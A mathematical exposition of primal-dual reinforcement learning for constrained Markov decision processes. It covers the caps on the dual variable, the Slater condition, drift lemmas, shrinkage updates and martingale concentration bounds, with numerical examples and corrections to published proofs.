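1. The agent estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past visits, shifting rewards up and costs down by an uncertainty bonus.
2. It works backwards from the last step to compute the action values of its current policy π_k, separately for reward (Q_r) and cost (Q_c). It truncates these values so that the bonuses cannot push them outside the possible range.
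3. It combines them into Q = Q_r − λ_k Q_c and multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ). It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives π_{k+1}. The step size is α = √(2 log A / (H²(1 + ρ)²K)).
4. It updates λ_k using the estimated cost of π_k, with step size η = ρ/(H√K), and clips the result to [0, ρ].
5. It runs π_k for one episode and adds the observations to its data.

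The strictly safe policy π̄ gives the bound λ* ≤ ρ, where ρ = (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄))/ξ. When the values are exact, the standard regret bound for the exponential update in step 3 gives R_π = H²(1 + ρ)√(2K log A).

Let N be the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K, the guarantees are

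- regret: H²√(SNAK) + H²(1 + ρ)√K
- signed violation: (1 + 1/ρ) H²√(SNAK) + H²√K.

The theorem as printed omits a factor of √A that follows from the lemma used to prove it. The first term in each line comes from learning the environment, and the second comes from adjusting the policy and λ gradually.

The dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues replans fully in every episode, and the second term in its regret bound is only ρH√K. When ρ is large, updating the policy gradually therefore makes this term larger by about a factor of H, but it requires less computation.

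A small slack makes ρ large, which increases the regret bound but hardly affects the violation bound, because the step size η grows with ρ and so λ rises faster when it has further to rise. The 2017 method of Yu, Neely and Wei does not adjust its step size to the slack in this way, and its violation bound is proportional to √K/ξ.

### How large should the cap be?

The proof for OptPrimalDual-CMDP has a gap in its choice of the cap ρ. It uses a comparison theorem that requires ρ to be at least 2λ*, but the strictly safe policy guarantees only that ρ is at least λ*. In the two-action example, ρ and λ* are both 5/3, so the theorem's requirement is not met.

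This matters if we run the algorithm on the example with exact rewards and costs, K = 10,000 and the step sizes above. The agent starts by choosing both actions with equal probability, then chooses the risky action more often while λ rises. After about 670 episodes, λ reaches its cap and the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.86. Both actions then have the same value, so the policy stops changing. The policy is unsafe, so λ stays at the cap. Each later episode adds 0.217 units of violation, and the total reaches about 2,100 by the end of the run. Estimation errors would break the exact tie, but the proof does not rely on this.

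A larger cap fixes this. Efroni and colleagues remark that any cap above ρ would also work. A cap of 2ρ ensures that U − λ* is at least ρ and changes only the constants in the theorem. In the example, with a cap of 10/3 and step sizes adjusted to match, λ continues past 5/3 and pushes the policy back towards caution. The signed violation then never exceeds about 100.

Too large a cap is also a problem, because both parts of R grow with U. The table shows what the comparison argument gives for the example with exact costs, K = 10,000, and U in place of ρ in both step sizes.

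| Cap U | Bound on regret | Bound on signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 369 | none |
| 5/3 | 397 | none |
| 2 | 453 | 1,660 |
| 10/3 | 677 | 506 |
| 10 | 1,795 | 275 |
| 100 | 16,892 | 223 |

Raising the cap U above 10 hardly improves the violation bound. At U = 100, the regret bound is useless because it exceeds the 5,000 that an agent loses by always playing cautiously.

The same trade-off appears in the work of Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. The number of updates their method needs for a given accuracy is proportional to

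U² (1 + 1/(U − λ*)²).

For λ* = 5/3, this expression is 40 at U = 2, about 15 at U = 10/3 and about 101 at U = 10. They set U to twice their upper bound on λ*.

The user has to supply ρ or a lower bound on the slack before learning starts. Underestimating the slack makes the cap larger than necessary, which weakens the regret guarantee. Overestimating it can put the cap below λ*, and then the agent may violate the constraint forever. In the variant with costs 0.51 and 0.49, a user who assumes a slack of 0.05 gets a cap of U = 2H/0.05 = 40, which is below λ* = 50. If the dual variable stays at its cap for a long time, the cap may be too low, although an unattainable threshold also causes this.

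### Several constraints

With m constraints, each has its own dual variable, and the Lagrangian contains one penalty for each. The Slater condition now requires a single policy that satisfies every constraint with slack at least ξ. The earlier proof then bounds the sum of the correct multipliers:

λ*_1 + … + λ*_m ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ H/ξ.

This limit does not grow with the number of constraints, although each additional constraint may reduce the slack.

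Having a separate strictly safe policy for each constraint is not enough. Suppose we add a second constraint to the example that requires the agent to take the risky action at least half the time, written as 0.8 − 0.6p ≤ 0.5. Each constraint alone leaves plenty of slack, but only p = 0.5 satisfies both. The Lagrangian is

p + (λ_1 − λ_2)(0.3 − 0.6p),

so it depends only on the difference between the two dual variables. Any pair with λ_1 = λ_2 + 5/3 is correct, and both can be arbitrarily large.

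The comparison argument also needs a change. Suppose we want to bound the violation of constraint i and compare the dual variables with a vector that has U in position i and zeros elsewhere. The agent may also have earned extra reward by violating the other constraints, and this comparison charges nothing for those violations. Buckley and colleagues instead use the vector of correct multipliers λ* and replace only its i-th entry by U. The terms for all other constraints then cancel, leaving

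Violation_i ≤ R / (U − λ*_i).

Each cap therefore only has to exceed the largest individual multiplier, whereas the proof by Efroni and colleagues requires a cap above the sum of all the multipliers. In either case, R grows with m because the combined penalty can reach mU per unit of cost.

Buckley and colleagues study a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. They count the samples it needs to find a good policy. Their problem has no fixed end, and later rewards count less. Writing H for the resulting effective horizon, the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

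- mSAH³/ε² if the policy may lose ε in reward and exceed each threshold by ε
- m³SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) if it may lose ε in reward but must satisfy every constraint.

Ten constraints thus multiply the first number by 10 and the second by 1,000. The m³ arises partly because the proof must hold for every combination of dual variables on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. Having many constraints probably doesn't make m³ growth unavoidable. Buckley and colleagues point out that the number of samples an earlier method needs under the strict requirement is only proportional to m, although its dependence on the horizon is worse, H⁶ instead of H⁵.

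### What is left without a strictly safe policy?

Primal-dual methods for constrained MDPs still commonly assume the Slater condition. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) makes this assumption even though its agent is given the cost function in advance.

One way to avoid assuming that a strictly safe policy exists is to loosen the thresholds. Buckley and colleagues, who allow a violation of ε, relax each threshold by 3ε/8, so any policy that satisfied the original constraints becomes strictly safe. The cap on the dual variable is then of order H/ε, which grows as the allowed violation shrinks.

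The same idea works over K episodes, but the rates get worse. If we raise the threshold from b to b + ε, the best safe policy has slack ε and a cap of 2H/ε is enough. The regret bound is then of order √K/ε, ignoring factors of H, S and A. The violation of the original threshold is of order √K + εK. Choosing ε = K^(−1/4) makes both of order K^(3/4).

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, report the same K^(3/4) rate for the best earlier method that also handles arbitrarily changing constraints. They improve the rate to √K, for both signed and strong violation, when constraint costs come from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm has no dual variable. It keeps a set of policies that could still be safe given the data, and in each episode it picks one with high estimated reward that is not too far from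 the previous policy. With high probability, the set contains every truly safe policy and so never becomes empty.

The linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues work in a similar way and need only a safe policy, not a strictly safe one. √K bounds in constrained MDPs therefore do not require the Slater condition. However, methods that do without the condition in this way must solve a constrained optimisation problem in every episode, which primal-dual methods were meant to avoid.

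Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, keep the dual variable and remove the assumption by changing the update. The setting is that of Yu, Neely and Wei's 2017 work, with a random cost function c_k revealed after each choice x_k. The queue follows

Q_{k+1} = Q_k + c_k(x_k) − b − z_k,

where z_k is a correction that removes part of the recorded violation. The queue may become negative. The price on cost is λ_k = γ_k exp(γ_k Q_k), with γ_k of order 1/√k, so it is always positive and rises steeply when the queue is long.

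A large dual variable is a problem for the learner because it makes the objective steeper. The learner's regret bound contains a term proportional to √(Σ λ_k²), which could become very large. In the 2017 method, the slack shrinks the queue, which limits such terms. Yu, Lee and Lee instead choose z_k so that λ_k z_k offsets round k's increase in this term.

The total violation equals Q_{K+1} + Σ z_k, so a large z_k stabilises the queue but leaves more of the violation out of it. Yu, Lee and Lee prove that the sum of the corrections grows slowly enough. They also show that the regret plus exp(γQ) is roughly of order √K at the end of the run. The regret cannot be lower than a negative multiple of K, so exp(γQ) is at most of order K. Taking logarithms, with γ of order 1/√K, shows that Q is at most of order √K log K.

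The resulting rates are:

| Guarantee | Regret | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | √K | √K log K |
| With probability at least 1 − δ | √K + √(log(1/δ)) | √K log(K/δ) + log^(3/2)(K/δ) |

None of these bounds depends on the slack. For K = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the new expected bound, √K log K, is smaller than the older √K/ξ only when the slack ξ is below about 0.11. At the example's slack of 0.3, the new bound is about 920 and the older one is 333. The new bound's practical advantage is that the user does not have to estimate the slack or fix K in advance.

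The theorems of Yu, Lee and Lee assume that the learner knows the convex set from which it chooses and sees the whole cost function after each round. A constrained MDP meets these assumptions if the transition probabilities are known and the agent learns the cost of every action in every state after each episode. The possible visit frequencies then form a known convex set, and expected cost is linear in them. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and sees costs only for the actions it took, so the theorems do not cover it. Extending them would require showing that the correction still works when the dual variables multiply the estimation errors.

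## How is an uncapped dual variable bounded when its inputs are random?

Without a cap, the user does not have to bound the correct multiplier in advance, and λ_{K+1}/η still accounts for all of the measured violation. But something else must then keep λ from growing.

When the update uses exact expected costs, a short induction bounds λ. Suppose the agent always plays the best response to λ_k, and let λ̄ be a level above which every best response costs at most b. If λ_k is above λ̄, the update cannot raise it. If λ_k is at or below λ̄, one update can take it at most η times the largest excess cost above λ̄. In the two-action example with η = 0.01, λ therefore never exceeds 5/3 + 0.003. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses an induction of this kind for several agents that share constraints. Its algorithm updates the multipliers with sampled violations, but its theorem replaces these with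 their averages, so it does not account for the noise.

The induction fails when costs are sampled. The cautious action still incurs a cost of 1 in one episode out of five on average, and each such episode raises λ by 0.005. A long enough run of these episodes could push λ far above 5/3, so any useful bound can hold only with high probability.

### Why the price falls on average

Drift is the expected change of λ given the past. A strictly safe policy π̄ makes the drift negative once λ is high enough. The best response π_k does at least as well as π̄ on the Lagrangian:

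V_r(π_k) + λ_k (b − V_c(π_k)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ_k ξ.

Rewards over an episode lie between 0 and H, so rearranging gives

V_c(π_k) − b ≤ −ξ + H/λ_k.

When λ_k is at least 2H/ξ, the right side is at most −ξ/2, so λ falls by at least ηξ/2 per episode on average. In the example, this guarantees an average fall of at least 0.0015 per episode once λ is above 6.67. The actual average fall is 0.003 per episode, and it begins once λ passes 5/3, because the agent then switches to the cautious action.

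A bound requires a limit on the size of each change as well as negative drift, because a process with negative drift can still reach high peaks. For example, a process that falls by 1 in most episodes but jumps by 1,000 in one out of 10,000 still falls on average. The dual variable's changes are limited because each update moves it by at most η times the largest possible difference between cost and threshold.

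### The drift lemma

The 2017 work of Yu and colleagues turns these two properties into a high-probability bound. Let Z_k be a random process that starts at zero, and suppose that

- Z changes by at most d in any episode
- whenever Z_k is at or above a level a ≥ 0, its expected change over the next n episodes, given the past, is at most −nζ, where 0 < ζ ≤ d.

Then for every episode k and every μ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − μ,

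Z_k ≤ a + n (4d²/ζ) [ log(1 + (8d²/ζ²) e^{ζ/(4d)}) + log(1/μ) ].

Without the last term, log(1/μ), the right side bounds the average of Z_k. Hajek proved a version for n = 1 in 1982, and *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) mentions its later use in queues and stochastic optimisation. That paper applies the version for general n to several decision processes that share constraints.

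The proof applies Markov's inequality to e^{rZ}, for a small r > 0, instead of to Z. If the average of e^{rZ} stays bounded, this gives a bound on Z that grows as log(1/μ) rather than 1/μ.

1. **Choose r.** Set r = ζ/(4nd²). Over n episodes Z changes by at most nd, so rZ changes by at most ζ/(4d), which is no more than 1/4. For such small numbers x, e^x ≤ 1 + x + 2x².

2. **Show contraction above the level.** If Z_k ≥ a, the inequality for e^x gives

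   E[e^{rZ_{k+n}} | past] ≤ e^{rZ_k} (1 − rnζ + 2r²n²d²).

The choice of r makes the last term equal to rnζ/2. The bracket is then ρ = 1 − ζ²/(8d²), which is less than 1.

3. **Iterate.** If Z_k < a, then Z_{k+n} is at most a + nd. Combining the two cases gives

   E[e^{rZ_{k+n}}] ≤ ρ E[e^{rZ_k}] + e^{r(a+nd)}.

   Repeated use produces a geometric series, so E[e^{rZ_k}] never exceeds e^{ra} (1 + e^{rnd}/(1 − ρ)).

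4. **Apply Markov's inequality.** The probability that Z_k reaches z is at most e^{−rz} E[e^{rZ_k}]. Setting this equal to μ and solving for z gives the lemma.

The exponential appears only in the proof. Unlike in the method of Yu, Lee and Lee, the price itself stays proportional to the queue.

### The example calculated twice

With sampled costs and η = 0.01, λ moves by 0.005 in every episode. Above 5/3 it rises with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.8. The lemma therefore applies with a = 5/3, d = 0.005, ζ = 0.003 and n = 1. To cover all 10,000 episodes with total failure probability 0.01, set μ = 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Then 4d²/ζ is 0.0333, the first logarithm is 3.29 and the second is 13.82. The bound is

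5/3 + 0.0333 × (3.29 + 13.82) ≈ 5/3 + 0.57 ≈ 2.24.

This process is simple enough that we can also calculate directly how likely λ is to reach a given height above 5/3. λ takes only multiples of 0.005, so every excursion above 5/3 starts with a step from 1.665 to 1.67. Let j be the number of steps above 1.665. During the excursion, 4^j stays constant on average, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (1/4) = 1. It starts at 4, and ends at 1 if λ falls back to 1.665 or at 4^m if λ first reaches m steps above it. The probability of reaching m steps is therefore 3/(4^m − 1), which falls by about a factor of four with each additional step.

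A height of 1.72 is 11 steps up, so one excursion reaches it with probability 3/(4¹¹ − 1), about 7 in 10 million. Each excursion takes at least two episodes, so at most 5,000 occur in 10,000 episodes, and the chance that any reaches 1.72 is at most 0.0036. After λ first passes 5/3, the same calculation applies to excursions below it. With probability above 0.99, λ stays between 1.62 and 1.715, within 0.05 of 5/3, from then through episode 10,000.

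The lemma's margin of 0.57 is thus more than ten times too wide. It uses an exponential rate of r = 30, while the exact rate is (log 4)/0.005 ≈ 277. Most of this gap comes from the proof's 2x² term. For small x, e^x is close to 1 + x + x²/2, and using x²/2 instead would allow rates up to 2ζ/d² = 240. With 2x² the limit is 60, and the lemma uses half of that to obtain contraction.

This looseness matters little here. Dividing by η bounds the measured violation at 224, compared with 171.5 from the direct calculation, and most of either figure comes from λ rising to 5/3. If only the final value of λ matters, μ = 0.01 is enough and the lemma gives 193. But the margin is also proportional to n. With n = 100 and the other constants unchanged, the margin would be 57, while λ cannot exceed 50 in 10,000 episodes even if every episode incurs a cost.

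### Why drift is measured over √K rounds

An agent that always plays the best response changes its behaviour as soon as λ passes 5/3. Yu and colleagues' learner reacts more slowly because its penalty on squared movement has weight K. Its dual variable is λ = Q/√K, where Q is the virtual queue, so the step size is η = 1/√K, or 0.01 for K = 10,000.

Suppose this learner starts by always taking the risky action and λ is 2. This λ is high enough to favour the cautious action, but the penalty limits the average change in the probability of risky play to about 0.001 per round. At a constant λ, that probability would take about 500 rounds to fall to 0.5, and the queue would grow on average throughout. One-round drift can therefore be positive even when λ is well above 5/3.

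The proof compares the learner with a strictly safe point x̄. In each round, the penalty contributes K times the reduction in the squared distance to x̄. When these reductions are added over a block of n rounds, all but the first and last distances cancel, so the penalty contributes at most K times the squared diameter of the set of choices, however long the block is. The slack contributes about −ξQ in every round. A longer block therefore makes the penalty smaller relative to the slack, but Q can also change more within it.

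In the two-action example, with ξ = 0.3, their formula for the level above which the queue has negative n-round drift is

1.65n + 6.67 K/n + 6.67√K + 7.5.

For K = 10,000, this level is about 67,300 at n = 1, 1,506 at n = 100 and 17,200 at n = 10,000. The queue rises by at most 0.5 per round, so it cannot exceed 5,000, and the levels at n = 1 and n = 10,000 are therefore useless as bounds. The terms in n and K/n balance when n is of order √K, and the level is then also of order √K.

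*A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) studies a method without this delay. At each step, the method picks whichever of all possible decisions minimises its bound on the drift, so it always does at least as well on that bound as the strictly safe policy. Bounding the drift over one step is therefore enough to prove an exponential tail bound on the queue. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints: Zero Constraint Violation and Bandit Feedback* (2023) studies a method that moves gradually, and measures drift over about √t rounds at time t, so the block length grows during the run.

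Yu and colleagues need the queue bound in every round, since the learner's moves depend on the queue and add to the violation. In the example, their result is

violation ≤ Q_{K+1} + √K/2 + (1/(2K)) Σ Q_k.

They apply the lemma with μ = δ/(K+1), which bounds the whole sequence of queues by a term of order √K log(K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. A bounded queue also matters for regret, because the sampling noise there is multiplied by λ_k, and Azuma's inequality, the standard tool for such sums, requires bounded terms.

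The constants are large. For K = 10,000, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the complete bound on the example's queue is about 125,000, while the queue can reach at most 5,000. The bound drops below the possible maximum only after about 11 million rounds. The theorem therefore establishes how fast violation can grow, but it is little use for bounding violation in a run of ordinary length.

### The upper-confidence primal-dual algorithm

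Qiu and colleagues extend this argument to constrained MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while cost functions come from a fixed distribution. The agent sees both functions in full after each episode. Its dual variable is λ = Q/(H√K), and its objective penalizes changes to its planned visit frequencies. The penalty is HK times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence can be infinite if the old plan gives some transition zero frequency, so the algorithm first mixes a fraction 1/K of a uniform plan into the old one.

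Qiu and colleagues replace the Slater condition with an assumption about the correct multipliers. For any block of √K consecutive episodes, the constrained problem with the block's average reward function must have at least one correct multiplier, and none may exceed a constant B. They need this for every block because the rewards, and hence the multipliers, can change during the run.

For constraints of the form V_c(π) ≤ b, this assumption is equivalent to the Slater condition, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as weaker. They note that the Slater condition implies it, and the converse can be shown by supposing that no policy has expected cost below b. The term λ(b − V_c(π)) is then never positive, so raising λ cannot raise the Lagrangian of any policy. Every number above a correct multiplier is therefore also correct, and the set of correct multipliers is unbounded. With several constraints,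 a separating-hyperplane argument gives the same result. The assumption still requires a strictly safe policy, but it states this requirement in terms of multipliers instead of slack.

Let D(λ) again be the highest value of the Lagrangian at multiplier λ. The proof uses the assumption to show that, for some constants ϑ and σ, D(λ) exceeds its minimum by at least σ times the distance from λ to the nearest correct multiplier whenever that distance is at least ϑ. In the example, D has slope −0.3 below 5/3 and 0.3 above it, so σ = 0.3. Because rewards are bounded, D can keep rising at rate σ when λ is large only if the best response has a cost below b by nearly σ. This slack produces the negative drift. With one constraint, σ cannot exceed the largest slack of any policy, so a problem with little slack also has a small σ.

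Because the agent plans with a confidence set of possible transition probabilities, the argument also needs the true probabilities to lie in that set. On this good event, the agent could have chosen any policy's true visit frequencies as its plan, so its optimistic plan does at least as well on the penalised objective. The queue then has average drift of at most −σ/2 per episode over a block of √K episodes, once it is above a level of order √K. The drift lemma, with d = 2H, keeps the queue below order √K up to logarithms. For fixed ϑ, the price stays of order

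B + (H/σ) log(HSAK/(σδ)).

It therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, even though the algorithm has no cap and the user does not supply the slack.

There is a gap in the step that includes the possibility of a bad event. Let p be the probability that some confidence set misses the truth. Qiu and colleagues bound the average drift by

−(σ/2)(1 − p) + 2Hp,

which is at most −σ/4 when p ≤ 1/(4 + 8H/σ). But p is the probability before the run begins, whereas the lemma needs negative drift given every possible past. After an unlucky start the chance of failure can be much higher, and it is 1 once a confidence set has already missed the truth.

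Modifying the process closes this gap. The probability of failure, conditional on the run so far, is a non-negative martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. It starts at p, so by a standard inequality the probability that it ever reaches the limit p₀ = 1/(4 + 8H/σ) is at most p/p₀. The modified process follows the real queue until the conditional probability reaches p₀, and from then on it falls by 2H per episode. It satisfies the lemma's conditions for every possible history, and it equals the real queue throughout the run with probability at least 1 − p/p₀. The allowed failure probability of the confidence sets must then be multiplied by p₀, which changes only logarithmic terms in the bound.

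The final theorem bounds regret at the same order as signed violation, HS√(AK) up to logarithmic factors. With H = 10, A = 5 and 10 states at each step, S is 100 over all steps. After 10,000 episodes the formula gives about 224,000, compared with 707,000 for the bound of Efroni and colleagues on the same problem. The theorem's bound falls below the possible maximum, HK, after S²A = 50,000 episodes instead of 500,000. The comparison somewhat favours Qiu and colleagues, because their agent sees the whole cost function after each episode.

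These figures also omit the constants, including 1/σ. With σ = 0.3, the drift lemma gives a coefficient of 64H²/σ ≈ 21,000 on √K, not counting the logarithms. The resulting queue bound falls below HK only after several billion episodes.

### Shrinking the price in every round

Another way to control the dual variable is to reduce it by a small fraction before adding the new violation. Write g_k = C_k − b for the measured excess cost in episode k. The update is

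λ_{k+1} = max(0, (1 − ηθ) λ_k + η g_k),

where θ > 0 sets the strength of the shrinkage and ηθ ≤ 1. If g_k never exceeds G, then λ never exceeds G/θ. It starts below this level, and an update from λ_k ≤ G/θ gives at most

(1 − ηθ) G/θ + ηG = G/θ.

This holds in every run, with no assumption about the distribution of costs, the agent's policy or the existence of a strictly safe policy.

The price of this certainty is a bias. Rearranging the update and adding over episodes gives

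Σ g_k ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + θ Σ λ_k.

The last term is the bias, which is about θλ* per episode if λ settles near λ*. The ceiling λ_k ≤ G/θ alone does not usefully bound this term, since substituting it gives GK, the largest violation possible.

The table applies the update to the two-action example with η = 0.01 and K = 10,000. The ceilings use G = 0.5, which covers sampled costs. The violations come from running the update with exact expected costs.

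| Shrinkage θ | Ceiling on λ | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 167 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 183 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 329 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,775 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3,000 |

At θ = 0.2, constant risky play raises λ only to 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the agent never switches. The ceilings of 500 and 50 add no information, because λ cannot exceed 50 in 10,000 episodes. In general, the ceiling G/θ is lower than the trivial limit ηGK only when θ > 1/(ηK). If λ stays near λ*, the bias θλ*K is then larger than the λ*/η units of violation that accumulate while λ climbs to λ*. Shrinkage strong enough to give a useful ceiling therefore at least roughly doubles the violation.

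Mahdavi and colleagues introduced this kind of regularisation in 2011 by subtracting a multiple of λ² from the Lagrangian. Subtracting θλ²/2 changes the slope in λ from g_k to g_k − θλ_k, and a step along that slope is the shrinking update. The comparison argument used for capped methods still works, with extra terms from the regularisation. As before, let R_π be the regret of the policies on the priced objective. With exact costs between −G and G relative to the threshold,

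Regret + λ · Violation ≤ R_π + 2ηKG² + (λ²/2)(1/η + θK) − (θ/2) Σ λ_k²

for every fixed λ ≥ 0. The last term is useful because R_π often contains a positive multiple of Σ λ_k², and a large enough θ cancels it.

Suppose that after this cancellation the policy terms are of order √K, and let η and θ be of order 1/√K. Setting λ = 0 gives regret of order √K. For positive total violation, choosing λ = Violation/(1/η + θK) gives

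Regret + Violation² / (2(1/η + θK)) ≤ a term of order √K.

Regret can be as low as −HK, so without further assumptions the squared violation is at most of order K^(3/2). The violation is then at most of order K^(3/4), the rate Mahdavi and colleagues obtained. If a strictly safe policy exists, regret is at least −λ* times the violation, and the same inequality bounds the violation at order √K.

*Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* uses the ceiling differently, for constraints that change over time. In its drift bound, the ceiling multiplies the change from one constraint function to the next, so a low ceiling limits how much abrupt changes add to the bound. The minimum queue length multiplies the violation in each round, so the proof can bound strong violation. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) combines shrinkage and drift.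 It shrinks the dual variable in every episode and still uses a strictly safe policy to bound it.

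## How do martingale inequalities turn sampled costs into a high-probability bound?

With sampled costs, the true violation is the measured violation plus the sum of the sampling errors

X_k = V_c(π_k) − C_k.

X_k is positive when an episode's cost is below its policy's expected cost, so the update uses too low a value. A guarantee for a single run requires an upper bound on the sum of these errors.

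### Errors that depend on the past

The errors are not independent, because a costly episode raises λ, which can change the next policy and so the distribution of the next error. In the two-action example, the error is 0.8 or −0.2 after the risky action and 0.2 or −0.8 after the cautious one. Inequalities for independent samples therefore do not apply directly.

What the errors have in common is their average given the history, which is everything the agent has observed before the episode, including its own random choices. The algorithm computes π_k and λ_k from this history, so both are fixed when episode k begins. Only the randomness within the episode remains, and averaging over it gives

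E[C_k | history] = V_c(π_k), and hence E[X_k | history] = 0.

A random quantity with this property is a martingale difference, and the running total M_k = X_1 + … + X_k is a martingale.

This makes the errors uncorrelated even though they are dependent. When episode k begins, every earlier error X_j is known, so the average of X_j X_k given the history is X_j times zero. The variances therefore add up as they would for independent errors. Each variance is 0.16 in the example, which gives the standard deviation of 40 for the total error over 10,000 episodes.

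The property fails if the agent evaluates a policy on the same data it used to choose that policy. Suppose the agent sees what both actions would have cost in an episode, picks the one with the lower cost for the next episode, and records that lower cost. The recorded cost is 1 only when both actions cost 1, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the two costs are independent. The true expected cost of either action is at least 0.2. On average, the record is therefore too low by at least 0.04 per episode, and these errors add up to at least 400 over the run.

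### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Suppose that, given the history, each error lies in an interval of length ℓ. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality states that for every z > 0

P(M_K ≥ z) ≤ exp(−2z² / (Kℓ²)).

Setting the right side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

ℓ √(K log(1/δ) / 2).

The cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so ℓ = H.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to e^{rM_K} for some r > 0, much as the drift lemma does. It starts with a single error and shows that

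E[e^{rX_k} | history] ≤ e^{r²ℓ²/8}.

This follows from treating the logarithm of the left side as a function of r. At r = 0 the logarithm is zero, and its slope is zero because X_k has mean zero. Its second derivative is the variance of X_k under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, so it is at most ℓ²/4, the largest variance possible on an interval of length ℓ. The logarithm is therefore at most r²ℓ²/8.

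We can then average over the errors one at a time, starting with the last. M_{K−1} is already known before the last episode, so averaging over that episode multiplies e^{rM_{K−1}} by at most e^{r²ℓ²/8}. Repeating this for all K episodes gives E[e^{rM_K}] ≤ e^{Kr²ℓ²/8}, even if the errors are not independent. By Markov's inequality, the probability that M_K reaches z is at most e^{−rz + Kr²ℓ²/8}, which is smallest at r = 4z/(Kℓ²).

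Yu and colleagues state the inequality for errors between −c and c, which corresponds to ℓ = 2c. With c = 1, their version gives a bound of 303 for the example at δ = 0.01. But once the history has fixed the policy, the error lies between V_c(π_k) − 1 and V_c(π_k), an interval of length 1, so the sharper version above gives a bound of 152.

The previous section showed that λ stays at or below 1.715 with probability above 0.99, so the measured violation is at most 171.5. Adding 152 gives a bound of about 323 on the true violation. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability 0.01, so the total holds with probability at least 0.98. Reducing each failure probability to 0.005 raises the total to 334, which holds with probability at least 0.99. By comparison, always taking the risky action gives a violation of 3,000. The actual violation averages about 167 with a standard deviation of about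 40, and about 99% of runs stay below 260.

Both parts of the bound grow like √K if the step size shrinks like 1/√K. For a million episodes with η = 0.001, the total is about 3,200, or 0.0032 per episode instead of 0.032.

The same inequality turns the violation bounds of Yu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues into bounds on V_c. Their bounds use the cost functions revealed during the run, whereas V_c uses the mean cost function. The agent fixes each policy before it sees that episode's cost function, so the differences between the revealed and mean costs of its policies are again martingale differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, they add at most H√(K log(1/δ)/2), which is about 1,520 for H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The main formula of Qiu and colleagues gives 224,000 for a modest problem of that length, so the addition is comparatively small.

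### When the dual variable multiplies the noise

The regret bound needs a harder sum. With exact costs, the regret of an agent that always plays the best response is at most ηKH²/2. With sampled costs, a single run has the additional term

Σ λ_k (C_k − V_c(π_k)).

Its terms are still martingale differences, because the history fixes λ_k before the episode. But each term has range λ_k H, and without a cap the only guaranteed limit on λ_k is of order ηHK. In the example, λ can reach 50, and Azuma–Hoeffding with this range gives a bound of 7,587. This bound is useless because even an agent that always plays cautiously loses only 5,000.

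Although λ rarely exceeds 1.715, we cannot apply the inequality to only the runs in which it never does, because selecting runs by what happens later destroys the martingale property. Suppose λ_k is exactly 1.715, so that the agent takes the cautious action. A cost in this episode would raise λ to 1.72, so the episode never has a cost in the selected runs, and C_k − V_c(π_k) is always −0.2 instead of zero on average. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* gives the same warning about considering only runs with small noise.

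The repair is to truncate λ_k inside the proof, leaving the algorithm as it is. Choose a level L and replace λ_k by min(λ_k, L). The truncated value still depends only on the history, so the new terms are martingale differences, and each lies in an interval of length LH in every run. Azuma–Hoeffding therefore applies to their sum. The truncated and original sums are equal unless λ exceeds L at some point, so

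P( Σ λ_k (C_k − V_c(π_k)) ≥ LH √(K log(1/δ)/2) ) ≤ δ + P(λ_k > L for some k).

With L = 1.715, the example's noise term is at most 260 with probability at least 0.98. Adding the 12.5 from the step size gives a regret bound of about 273. For a capped method, L can be the cap, which makes the second failure probability zero.

Yu and colleagues prove a version in which the sum stops growing the first time the dual variable exceeds the level. The decision to stop depends only on the history, and a martingale stopped by such a rule remains a martingale. Their version also covers supermartingales, whose expected next value is at most the current one. They need this because their sum contains the cost of the best safe choice x* instead of the learner's own:

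Σ Q_k (c_k(x*) − b).

Since x* is safe, each term has mean at most zero given the history, so the running total is a supermartingale. Only large positive totals can weaken the regret bound, and the exponential argument limits these as well as it does for a martingale.

Lemma 6.5 of Qiu and colleagues applies this argument to constrained MDPs. Let ω be the level that the drift lemma gives for the queue Q_k, and let δ′ be the probability that the queue exceeds it in a given episode. Each term of the sum is at most 2Hω in size while the queue stays below ω. The lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − 2Kδ′,

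Σ Q_k (c_k(π*) − b) ≤ 2Hω √(K log(1/(Kδ′))).

Half of the failure probability 2Kδ′ covers the K occasions on which the queue could exceed ω, and the other half covers a failure of the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. The printed bound omits a factor of √2 that appears in the proof. Without this factor, the inequality guarantees only that the noise bound fails with probability at most √(Kδ′), which is 0.1 when Kδ′ = 0.01. The regret proof of Yu and colleagues omits a similar constant. Restoring these factors does not change the rates.

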